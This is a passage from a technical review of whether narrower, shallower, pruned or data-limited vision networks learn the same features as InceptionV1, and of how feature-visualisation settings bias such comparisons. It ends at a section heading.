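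Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used μP to train versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, that differed only in width. They first used an easy task, CIFAR-5m, which has about five million images in the style of CIFAR-10, and each network saw every image once. Networks with a width of about 128 or more had nearly the same error curve throughout training and gave nearly the same scores to individual test images.

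The agreement extended to the hidden layers. Before training, the inputs to the units in the last block followed a bell curve. Training changed the shape of this distribution in much the same way at every width. The CKA between each network's layers and those of the widest network also rose steadily with width.

ImageNet was harder. Networks of different widths agreed early in training, then the narrower ones fell behind, and the narrowest did so first. A width near 512 was close to enough for four passes through the data. After two passes, a simple formula fitted the training error very well:

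$$\text{loss} = C N^{-\beta} + D$$

The constants $C$, $\beta$ and $D$ depend on the task, and $D$ is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide network. Ability does not drop suddenly at any particular width. A half-width copy of InceptionV1 has between 128 and 512 units in each module. If the ResNet results also apply to InceptionV1, such a copy would resemble the original early in training on ImageNet and become less similar later.

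Some of the difference between a narrow network and a wide one is due to chance, because narrow networks vary more from seed to seed. Vyas and colleagues removed this variation by averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different random initial weights. The average of many narrow networks was still worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also have a systematic disadvantage that averaging doesn't remove.

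The agreement was weaker when the networks saw the same images many times. With 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, errors on the training images differed between networks at every width the researchers had the compute to train, although errors on new images still converged. In a harsher test, they used 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels. Errors on new images then differed between widths too, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wide ones.

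Vyas and colleagues compared errors, output scores and whole layers, but did not visualise any units. Their result makes it more plausible that a moderately narrow network has the same features as a wide one, but it is not evidence that the two networks divide those features among their units in the same way.

Narrow networks vary more between seeds than wide ones, so differences between one small network and one large one are hard to interpret without several seeds of the small network. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, with a different width for each group. They measured similarity within each group using a version of canonical correlation analysis and the same number of units every time. The wide networks resembled each other much more than the narrow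 ones did. However, similarity and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.96, so the experiment doesn't show whether width matters in itself or only because wider networks are better at the task. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the same broad trend in later work, with networks growing more similar as they become larger and more accurate.

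Gravity Jack, a company that builds neural networks for clients, ran an informal test on an easy task. It halved the number of filters in every convolutional layer of a network that decides whether a photographed face is looking left. The smaller network classified every test image correctly. Its feature visualisations looked "about the same" as the original network's, except that fewer were blank or showed only static. Adding or widening fully connected layers also made little difference to the visualisations.

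The company concluded that the smaller network had learned roughly the same thing. But it trained each version only once, compared the pictures by eye, and used a task with only two possible answers. Both networks also did poorly on photographs of three people from outside the dataset. The test suggests that the original network was larger than its task required, since some of its units apparently did nothing. It is weak evidence about networks trained on ImageNet, where distinguishing the classes uses many more features.

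### Depth and the block structure

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) compares width and depth most directly. Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A residual network has shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. One series of networks had narrow layers and ranged from 32 to 164 layers deep. Another had 14 to 38 layers that were up to ten times wider. The researchers trained each network ten times from different random seeds.

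Making the networks narrower or shallower reduced accuracy, and reduced it more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Narrowing a 14-layer network from twice the basic width to the basic width reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 67.8% on CIFAR-100. At the basic width, going from 164 layers to 32, about a fifth as many, reduced accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.9% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100.

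The similarity between hidden layers also depends on network size. Nguyen and colleagues calculated CKA similarity between every pair of layers within a network and drew the scores as a heat map. In small networks, the map was a fine checkerboard because layers just after a shortcut resemble one another. In very wide or very deep networks, a large bright square appeared, usually in the later layers, because a long run of layers had almost the same representation. They called this the *block structure*.

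Whether the block appears depends on the size of the network relative to its training set. When the researchers trained on less data, the block appeared in narrower and shallower networks as well. The block arises because its layers pass on a single dominant direction of variation. When the researchers removed that direction from the activations, the block almost vanished from the heat map. The layers in the block also contributed little to classification. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations barely improved from one end of the block to the other, and the researchers could delete some of the layers with little effect on accuracy. If the reference network has such a block, a shallower copy might therefore lose layers without losing many features.

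*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the dominant direction to a small group of images that produced far larger activations along it than the rest. These images looked alike in some simple way. In one 164-layer network, they all had blue backgrounds, and in a second network of the same design, trained from a different seed, they had white ones. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network, and plain white images strongly activated the second. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest activations along this direction removed the block in all three networks tested this way.

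The block is therefore a real response to the images, but chance partly determines which images produce it. When comparing such networks with CKA, it helps to check how much of each layer's variation lies along a single direction, and to repeat the comparison without the images that produce the block. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block. Penalising any direction that accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variation during training removed it, with no loss of accuracy.

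Morcos and colleagues found that wide networks trained from different seeds are more similar to each other than narrow ones are, which seems to conflict with this result. But the two studies used different networks and measures, and two wide networks could share most of their features and still differ in their dominant direction.

The 2020 study found that, outside the block, networks of different widths and depths were similar, and their layers corresponded by relative position. The layer halfway through a deep network was most like the one halfway through a shallow network, even if one was the 80th layer and the other the 20th. A fair comparison should therefore match layers by fraction of total depth. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that the early, middle and late layers of one network tend to match the early, middle and late layers of another.

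A shallower network may still lack features that take many steps to build. The network-dissection researchers found more detectors of objects and scenes in the later layers of every network they compared, and concluded that depth encourages more complex features. But their comparison between networks doesn't isolate depth, because the networks also differ in design and in the width of their last layers. ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) came below VGG even though it has more layers than the 16-layer version of VGG in the study.

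Two networks with the same accuracy can also have different strengths. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 narrow networks with 62 layers and 100 networks with 14 layers of twice the width. Both groups averaged about 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their mistakes differed much more than those of two groups with identical designs. On ImageNet, they compared a deeper and a wider version of ResNet-50, both about 78% accurate. The wide version was slightly better at buildings and landscapes (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep version was slightly better at consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). Both scored 81.6% on the 118 dog classes. The two versions showed small but statistically reliable differences in 419 of the 1,000 classes. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't prove that two networks use the same features, though a narrower, deeper network would not necessarily be worse at any large group of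 classes.

More recent work on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare the patches with each other, suggests that width and depth may affect features differently. *IRIS* (2026) examined how ready-made transformers represent the orientation of edges, using five model families that ranged from about 22 million to more than a billion weights. In most families, models of different sizes represented orientation similarly at the same relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, the only family whose models differ in width but not in number of layers. *IRIS* takes this as a sign that adding layers preserves the representation, while adding width changes it.

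A narrowed network may be a poor stand-in for the original, but the evidence for this comes from one model family, AIMv2. In the other families, larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. AIMv2 may also differ from those families for reasons other than width, such as its training. Vyas and colleagues trained their own networks, changing only the width, and found much more agreement. Both results can be right if width changes the representation when the training settings aren't adjusted for it.

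### Pruning a large network instead

Another way to get a smaller network is pruning, which means training a large network and then deleting part of it. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After training, they deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero. (The paper says they deleted the largest weights, but this is apparently a writing error, since the method they followed deletes the smallest.) They then reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights were left.

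The reset comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which showed that a large network contains much smaller ones that can train to about the same accuracy. Frankle and Bau chose the reset because it lets the pruned network learn different features if those suit its new size better.

One pruning study used network dissection to count concept detectors among 2,048 units near the end of the network. A unit counted as a detector if the area where it was most active and the area labelled with the concept overlapped by more than 5% of their combined area. Accuracy and the number of detectors barely changed with as few as 16.8% of the weights left. Down to that point, pruning made units neither much clearer, by removing clutter, nor much less clear, by forcing the network to compress its features. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was about one percentage point lower and the number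 of detectors had begun to fall. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts. The pattern was the same in all three networks tested, each from a different seed.

Some individual units changed in ways the totals don't show. With 89% of the weights pruned, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected something, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so a little over half of the original detectors kept their concept. Frankle and Bau did not reset and retrain the unpruned network in the same way, so some of these changes might have happened without pruning.

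These results don't show that training a small network would produce the same features. Frankle and Bau deleted connections, so their pruned network still had all 2,048 units in the layers they examined, each with fewer inputs, whereas a half-width network has half the units. Morcos and colleagues also note that, in earlier research on compression, networks that started with fewer weights ended up worse than networks pruned from a large one. One explanation is that a large network starts with more random weights, so it is more likely to contain a combination that trains well. If so, a small network may lack a feature that it has enough room to store, because training did not find the feature from its starting weights.

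Pruning doesn't save training compute, because one has to train the large network first, and in Frankle and Bau's procedure each further round of pruning repeats most of the training. But pruning could help to explain why a feature is missing. If a narrow network trained from scratch lacks a curve detector and a pruned network of the same width has one, width alone can't be the reason. That comparison would require deleting whole filters, which Frankle and Bau did not try. They thought the network might lose concepts because it would have fewer units, or might keep them all and have a higher proportion of interpretable units.

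## What changes when the training data are cut

People who train a small network usually also give it less data, often by replacing ImageNet with CIFAR-10. This reduces the number of training images from about 1.2 million to 50,000, the number of classes from 1,000 to 10, and the width of each image from 224 pixels to 32. The images are also less varied, since they show only a few kinds of animal and vehicle.

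Different cuts to the training data should affect different features. Nearly every photograph contains edges and colour contrasts, so a network should be able to learn them from very few images. It needs more examples to learn features whose appearance varies between photographs, such as a head seen from different angles. To learn a dog-head detector, it needs photographs of dogs and probably a task in which recognising dogs helps. Varied photographs help it distinguish an object from its usual surroundings. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, the network can use a detector for green texture to identify dogs. Low resolution removes fine textures, such as fur, from the training images.

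### Fewer images

In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) trained AlexNet on about 1.28 million versions of a single picture, which they made by cropping, rescaling, rotating and recolouring it. A single picture can't supply class labels, so they used training methods that don't need any. In one of these, RotNet, the network learns to predict which multiple of 90 degrees each image has been rotated by.

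After training, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got right.

| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| RotNet, one image | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
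| RotNet, 1.28 million images | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| Class labels, 1.28 million images | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

The two RotNet rows differ only in the number of source images. One image was enough for the first layer and nearly enough for the second, but by the fifth layer the one-image RotNet was almost 15 points behind. This fits the expectation that early features need little data and later ones need a lot.

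The altered copies were essential. In a test on CIFAR-10 with another training method, training on a single image without them left the first layer no better than random weights (57.9% against 57.8%). Random cropping and rescaling alone raised the figure to 67.9%, slightly above the 66.5% of a network trained on all the images with labels. The choice of images also matters. With the same method on ImageNet, training on ten or 1,000 images gave worse results in every layer than training on one. This may be because Asano and colleagues picked the single image for its rich texture but drew the larger sets at random.

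Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, made a less drastic cut and kept the labels. They trained AlexNet five times on all 1,000 classes, with between 50 and 1,000 images per class, and then fine-tuned each network (continued its training) on data from other tasks. On a standard test of finding objects in photographs, the network trained on 1,000 images per class scored 58.3, compared with 57.0 for 500 images and 54.6 for 250. A network that started from random weights scored 41.3. Accuracy on ImageNet itself dropped faster as the number of images fell.

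This suggests that a network still learns most generally useful features from a quarter of the images. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network may have learned some of the missing features while training on the new task.

### Fewer classes

One can remove a class by deleting its photographs or by merging its label with others. Huh and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into 127 broad ones and kept all 1.2 million images in the training set. The object-finding score fell only from 58.3 to 55.5, and accuracy at recognising scenes fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. The network could still tell apart many of the original classes. When the researchers labelled each image by its nearest neighbour in the network's last layer, accuracy on the original classes was only about 15% lower than after training on those classes.

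So a network may develop features for distinguishing dogs even if its labels don't mention breeds. The many dog units in InceptionV1 could then be partly due to the number of dog photographs in ImageNet, not only the number of dog classes. Nobody has checked this by looking at the units of a network trained on merged labels.

Huh and colleagues also removed every ImageNet class that overlapped with the 20 categories in the object-finding test, which include dogs, cats and cars. The score barely changed (57.8 against 58.3). But they fine-tuned the network for the test on thousands of photographs of those categories, so we can't tell from the score whether it had a dog-head detector before fine-tuning.

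For a fixed number of images, the way they are divided into classes seems to matter little. With 250,000 images, 250 classes of 1,000 images gave a better score than 1,000 classes of 250 for object detection (54.8 against 52.5), but a slightly worse score for scenes (45.7 against 46.7). *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* notes that studies of networks with frozen features have produced conflicting results on whether the number of classes or the number of images per class matters more.

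Training on fewer classes may improve the features for those classes. Huh and colleagues split ImageNet into living things and mostly inanimate objects. A network trained on one half did better on that half than a network trained on all of ImageNet, when they retrained only the last layer of the latter. They suggest that unrelated classes can push training towards a worse solution.

Freezing the features gives a stricter test of whether they depend on the classes. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues trained AlexNet on man-made objects, froze some of its layers, and trained the rest on natural objects. Freezing the first layer did not reduce accuracy, but freezing later layers reduced it substantially. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment with ResNets. ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy even with all 49 convolutional layers frozen,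 while ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less.

If that pattern holds more widely, a small network's features depend more on which classes it was trained on, and removing classes will damage them more than it damages the reference network's features. But freezing layers can also reduce accuracy because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, so new layers may have trouble working with the frozen ones even if the frozen features are suitable.

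### Less variety

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which states that features people can interpret tend to form at a given level of abstraction, such as edges or whole objects, if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. They reason that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network can do without general features if it can memorise its training data. They don't expect varied data always to produce such features, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

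The evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character avoids saws and enemies to reach a coin. A convolutional network receives each frame of the game as a 64-by-64-pixel image, selects the next move, and estimates the chance of success.

The researchers trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. From a middle layer of each network, they extracted eight features, each a direction across the layer's units. Two of the researchers separately judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the network's estimate made sense. The table shows averages of their published results.

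| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the networks trained on few levels had largely memorised them. Interpretable features became common only once networks also did well on new levels.

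The ratings are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network was trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. They call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

Applying the result to photographs raises further problems. Adding levels increased both the amount of data and its variety, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The extra levels also varied only in layout, with coins and saws that looked much the same in all of them. Accordingly, the researchers found interpretable features for objects but not for simpler patterns, where the network seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of colours. A random sample of ImageNet photographs, by contrast, still contains many kinds of object, background and lighting.

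The ratings are also weak evidence about feature visualisations, since the researchers had to rely on dataset examples. Optimised images for CoinRun units beyond the first layer were featureless clouds of colour, although the same method worked on InceptionV1. Redrawing the game's objects at random and adding noise to the images did not help. The researchers think the game can be solved with simple visual shortcuts, however varied it looks. Variety may therefore matter only if the network must handle it to do the task.

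The single-image experiment is broadly consistent with the hypothesis. Cropping and rescaling one picture produces many different edges and textures but no new objects, and only the early layers did well. However, Asano and colleagues measured how useful the layers were for classification, not whether people could interpret their units.

### Lower resolution

Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels to 32 reduces its width by a factor of seven. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, so stripes or hairs spaced less than 14 pixels apart in the original disappear. A network trained on the small pictures can't learn those textures. The high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 would also have fewer fine patterns to respond to.

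Small images affect the architecture too. InceptionV1 halves its grid five times, so a 32-pixel image is reduced to a single position by the last modules, where eight of the nine weights in a 3-by-3 filter fall on padding. People training such networks on small images therefore often remove some of the early halvings, but this changes how much of the image each unit covers. The comparison then varies both the architecture and the data.

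Blurring avoids this problem because it removes detail without changing the picture's size. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, trained one network to recognise faces from heavily blurred images for 250 passes through the data and then from sharp ones for another 250. A second network saw only sharp images for all 500 passes. Even after its training on sharp images, the first network had filters that covered wider areas than the second's, as an earlier study had also found. Its features were also less useful for recognising new faces, indoor scenes and flowers.

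*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* summarises related work in which networks trained first on blurred images developed first-layer units that respond to coarser patterns. Networks trained first on grey images developed units that depend more on brightness than on colour. Training with several levels of blur, including strong blur, also makes networks rely more on overall shape and less on local detail. A reduced-scale network trained on such images might therefore have detectors for outlines where InceptionV1 has detectors for fur.

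These results don't transfer directly to CIFAR-10. Its images have low resolution, but an edge in them can still be one pixel wide, so a network can learn sharp edge detectors. A better test would be to train the same network on ImageNet photographs that had been shrunk and then enlarged to their original size. This would remove fine detail while keeping the same photographs, classes and architecture.

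### What the filters look like

Researchers can also study the effect of the data by comparing networks' weights. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3-by-3 filters from 647 networks trained on 71 datasets, including medical scans and astronomical images.

Each filter is a list of nine numbers, which they rescaled and wrote as a weighted sum of nine basic patterns. To compare two groups of filters, they calculated

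$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \hat{a}_i \,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}(P_i, Q_i)$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of the weight on pattern $i$ in the two groups. $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}$ measures how much they differ and is 0 when they are identical. $\hat{a}_i$ is the share of the variation among filters that pattern $i$ accounts for.

The filters differed little between most datasets and kinds of image. Retraining a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from different seeds gave almost the same distribution each time, with $D$ below 0.00053. Many of the larger differences came from *degenerate* layers, in which the filters were nearly all zero or were scaled copies of each other. Gavrikov and Keuper detected the copies by measuring each layer's entropy, which is 0 if every filter has the same shape and about 0.95 if all nine patterns contribute equally. The average over all layers was 0.69.

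Degeneration was common in large networks trained on small, easy datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same resolution, but CIFAR-10 has a tenth as many classes. When identical networks were trained on each, the CIFAR-10 networks had more near-zero filters and less variety in their later layers. Both groups degenerated more than networks trained on ImageNet, and in some later layers the entropy was close to 0. Visualising such a layer is likely to produce many blank or repetitive pictures, because the task did not require all of its filters.

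Networks can have similar filters but different features. Beyond the first layer, a filter works on the output of earlier units, not on pixels, so the same edge-shaped filter can detect the edge of a patch of fur in one network and the edge of a wheel in another. The collection is also less diverse than it looks, because more than half of the networks are ImageNet classifiers and many of the others contain one.

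Babaiee and colleagues tested whether filters learned on one dataset work on another. They used networks that split each convolution into two steps. A *depthwise* filter detects a spatial pattern within a single channel, and a *pointwise* step then mixes the channels. They trained the network on one dataset, froze its depthwise filters, and trained everything else on a different dataset.

Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, regardless of what the images showed. On 75,000 photographs of food, a network scored 87.3% with frozen filters learned from the same photographs, 87.6% with filters from ImageNet, and 79.1% with filters from about 2,000 photographs of flowers. On about 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs, it scored 52.4% with filters learned from those photographs and 63.9% with filters learned from 50,000 hand-drawn sketches. The smaller datasets were apparently too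 small for the network to learn good spatial filters, even for their own images.

A dog-head detector would depend heavily on the pointwise steps, which combine simpler features into more complex ones. When the researchers froze those instead, accuracy on the food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the frozen weights came from the same dataset. Freezing itself evidently disrupted training, so the experiment can't show whether the combinations are specific to a dataset.

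### Cutting the data and the network together

InceptionV1 has between five and six weights for every ImageNet training image. Training the same network on only 100 of the classes raises that to nearly 60. The network then has more freedom to overfit, learning accidental details of individual photographs, such as a watermark or an unusual background, because these lower the training error just as a real feature would. Halving the network's width as well removes about three quarters of the weights and lowers the ratio to about 14.

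A later experiment with depthwise filters shows that the ratio is only a rough guide. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) extracted eight typical filters from a trained network. Four of them closely match standard image-processing tools, such as a blur and a detector of gradual changes in brightness. They then trained new networks in which every depthwise filter was a frozen copy of one of the eight. On ImageNet, these networks did about as well as ordinary ones. The table gives their accuracy on two small datasets at four network sizes.

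| Network, smallest first | Pets, learned filters | Pets, eight fixed filters | Flowers, learned filters | Flowers, eight fixed filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atto | 38.4% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 77.8% |
| Femto | 36.3% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Pico | 40.1% | 72.8% | 60.2% | 77.2% |
| Tiny | 65.4% | 81.8% | 75.7% | 85.1% |

The largest network did best on both datasets, although it had the most weights per image. The fixed filters also helped it least, so it seems to have learned better filters from the same few photographs. Shrinking a network to suit a small dataset can therefore make its features worse.

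The filters learned from the flower dataset may be poor mainly because they were hardly trained, rather than because of overfitting. The researchers list 300 passes through the data and 4,096 images per update. The flower dataset has only 2,040 training images, so if they used the same settings there, each pass would allow about one update, for a total of about 300.

Cutting the data raises the same problem. A network trained on a quarter of the images for the same number of passes gets only a quarter as many updates. If the number of updates is kept the same instead, the network sees each image four times as often and has more opportunity to memorise it.

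To find out how data and network size interact, one needs at least four kinds of network: full and half width, each trained on all the images and on a quarter of them. Let $m(w, n)$ be the share of the reference network's features that turn up in a network of width $w$ trained on a fraction $n$ of the data. The interaction is

$$I = \bigl[m(1, 1) - m(\tfrac{1}{2}, 1)\bigr] - \bigl[m(1, \tfrac{1}{4}) - m(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{4})\bigr]$$

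The first bracket is the drop in score from halving the width with all the data, and the second is the drop with a quarter of the data. If $I$ is zero, one can measure the effects of width and data separately and add them. A positive $I$ means that width matters less when data are scarce, perhaps because the wide network has too few images to make use of its extra units. For $m(1, 1)$, one should train a new full-size network from another seed, since comparing the reference network with itself would give a perfect score. Saving copies of every network during training allows comparisons after equal numbers of passes through the data and after equal numbers of updates.

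## How the image-making procedure affects the comparison

Feature visualisations of a full-size and a half-width network depend on the program that makes them as well as on the networks. Many such programs follow the method in *Feature Visualization*, which was developed on InceptionV1. The same settings can give worse pictures of another network even if its features are just as clear.

### From noise to picture

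Different starting noise leads to different pictures. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes repeated runs on a network that predicts brain activity. The run with the highest activation did not always produce the clearest face. Even runs with the same seed diverged, because low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors isn't exactly repeatable. The paper recommends inspecting several runs before choosing a representative picture. When comparing two networks, however, showing every run is safer, because hand-picked pairs can mislead.

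Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the program behind the published InceptionV1 pictures treats the image as a sum of waves, some as broad as the canvas and others only a couple of pixels long:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

The program adjusts $z$, a list of numbers that set the strength and position of each wave, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into pixels. The factors in $w$ are larger for broad waves, so equal changes to the entries of $z$ alter those waves most. This suits photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Shapes emerge sooner, and fine noise builds up more slowly.

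Colours need a similar adjustment, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The InceptionV1 researchers measured these correlations in the training images and had the program adjust three uncorrelated mixtures of the colours. Their pictures looked much better and developed faster. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the waves and colour mixtures only speed up the optimisation or also change the final image.

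Before each step, the program also pads the edges of the image by 16 pixels, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Noise that activates the unit only in one exact position no longer helps, so it fades. A 16-pixel shift is about 7% of the width of a 224-pixel image but half the width of a 32-pixel one, so it may stop any large shape from forming in the smaller image.

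Penalties also change how the picture looks. *SALVE* (2025) combines a total variation penalty with a penalty on squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) adds a penalty that darkens the background. Someone comparing its pictures with the published InceptionV1 ones might mistake the dark backgrounds for a property of the network. Penalties on fine detail also weaken real edges, so they could hide part of what a high-low frequency detector responds to.

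To get several different pictures of one unit, the program makes them as a batch and adds a diversity term. For each picture, it calculates a table of how strongly every pair of units in the layer is active together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y)$$

Here $A_i(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $i$ at one position. If $G_a$ and $G_b$ are the tables for pictures $a$ and $b$, the diversity term is

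$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so $C$ is greatest when the pictures activate different combinations of units. Pushing the pictures to differ can also introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

The researchers stopped after 2,560 steps and published the resulting images, although they were still improving slowly. If a second network's images develop more slowly, they will look worse after the same number of steps.

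### Calibrating the settings for each network

Suppose that a unit in a small network responds exactly like one in the reference network, except that its activations are ten times smaller. If $a(x)$ is the reference unit's activation and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty $R(x)$, the program maximises the following for the small network:

$$\frac{a(x)}{10} - \lambda R(x) = \frac{1}{10}\bigl[a(x) - 10\lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

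The factor of a tenth outside the brackets makes little difference, because Adam, the optimiser used for the InceptionV1 pictures, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient. The factor of ten inside the brackets matters much more, because it multiplies the penalty on the small network's picture by ten. The picture comes out smoother, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network had lost fine detail.

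Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had to solve this kind of problem to test how well people understand units in nine networks. Settings tuned on InceptionV1 did not carry over well. The best number of steps and the best weight for the diversity term depended on the network and the unit's position in it, and sometimes differed between units in the same layer. Using the same values for every network would therefore have favoured some networks over others.

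They chose the diversity weight separately for each unit:

1. Record the highest activation that any natural image in the dataset produces in the unit.
2. Make pictures without the diversity term and check that they exceed that activation.
3. Add the term with a weight of 1, and multiply the weight by ten until the pictures no longer reach the activation from step 1.
4. Narrow down the largest weight that still works with six rounds of binary search, which halves the remaining range each time.

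The final pictures activate the unit at least as strongly as the best natural image does, so they can be compared between networks even if the networks' activations have different scales.

The paper gives two accounts of when the program stops. In the main text, the stopping rule depends on relative activation. In the appendix, the program takes at least 2,500 steps and stops once the gradient's average size is no longer falling.

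One rule that is easy to apply is to stop optimising each image when the unit's activation reaches a fixed multiple of its highest activation on any photograph. If those highest activations are 20 for a reference unit and 4 for a small network's unit, a multiple of 1.5 gives stopping points of 30 and 6. Stopping both at 30 would push the small network's unit to 7.5 times its highest activation on any photograph.

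Zimmermann and colleagues calibrated only the settings they considered most important and chose the best values by eye. They gave up on feature visualisation for vision transformers because the standard method gave incoherent images, and an existing adaptation added so much noise that it amounted to a random search. Calibration is slow, since one batch of pictures took between two and 90 minutes on a single graphics processor. The time depended mostly on the layer's width, because the computation needed for the diversity term grows with the square of the number of units.

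### Problems that come with a smaller network

Activation scales can differ between any two networks. For a network trained on small images, it is also unclear how large the canvas should be. A convolutional network will usually accept a larger image than those it was trained on, but its later units then receive input unlike what they received in training. When the goal is to activate a whole channel, repeating the same pattern across the canvas increases the total activation, so a larger canvas may just show more copies of that pattern.

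In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used the wave-based method to make pictures of ImageNet classes for full-size networks at two canvas sizes. When the canvas grew from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the share of pictures that the network assigned to the intended class fell from 21.3% to 3.4% for ResNet50 and from 60.1% to 14.3% for ConvNeXt, a newer network. Yet the researchers found high-resolution pictures easier to read. A picture can therefore look better to people while the network recognises it less well. This is not a direct test of an oversized input, because the program gave the networks resized crops of the canvas. The 2026 study with dark backgrounds avoided the problem by using a 128-pixel canvas for a network that takes 128-pixel images.

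The procedure can still produce poor pictures, even with small images. In a check on CIFAR-10, the network recognised only 6.0% of the wave-based pictures, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Small networks may also have smaller receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. Four successive layers of 3-by-3 filters cover an area 9 pixels wide if the filters move one pixel at a time. If the first two layers each halve the grid's width and height, the same four layers cover 23 pixels. Removing this early downsampling to suit small images therefore shrinks the receptive field of every later unit. On a large canvas, such a unit may appear to detect a repeating texture only because its receptive field is too small to contain a whole object. To avoid this, one can maximise the unit's activation at a single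 position and crop the picture to the receptive field.

Halving the resolution inside a network also affects the noise in its pictures. Pooling, and filters that move several pixels at a time, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and *Feature Visualization* suggests that these patterns may cause much of the noise in pictures made without a penalty. A network that halves the resolution fewer times may need different settings to suppress the noise.

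Some units never activate on real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ran all the ImageNet training images through four networks and counted the channels that stayed at zero. They found 8 in ResNet-18 (0.20%), 156 in ResNet-50 (0.69%), 433 in ResNet-152 (0.60%) and none in InceptionV1. CIFAR-10 networks may have more, since Gavrikov and Keuper found many near-zero filters in them.

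The visualisations of silent channels looked like those of other channels in the same layer, so a count of the clean pictures in each network could include units that contribute nothing. A unit that does contribute can also produce a blank picture. If its activation is zero for the starting noise, its gradient may be zero too, which leaves the program no direction in which to change the image. Blank pictures like those that Gravity Jack saw may come from such units.

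### When pictures and behaviour come apart

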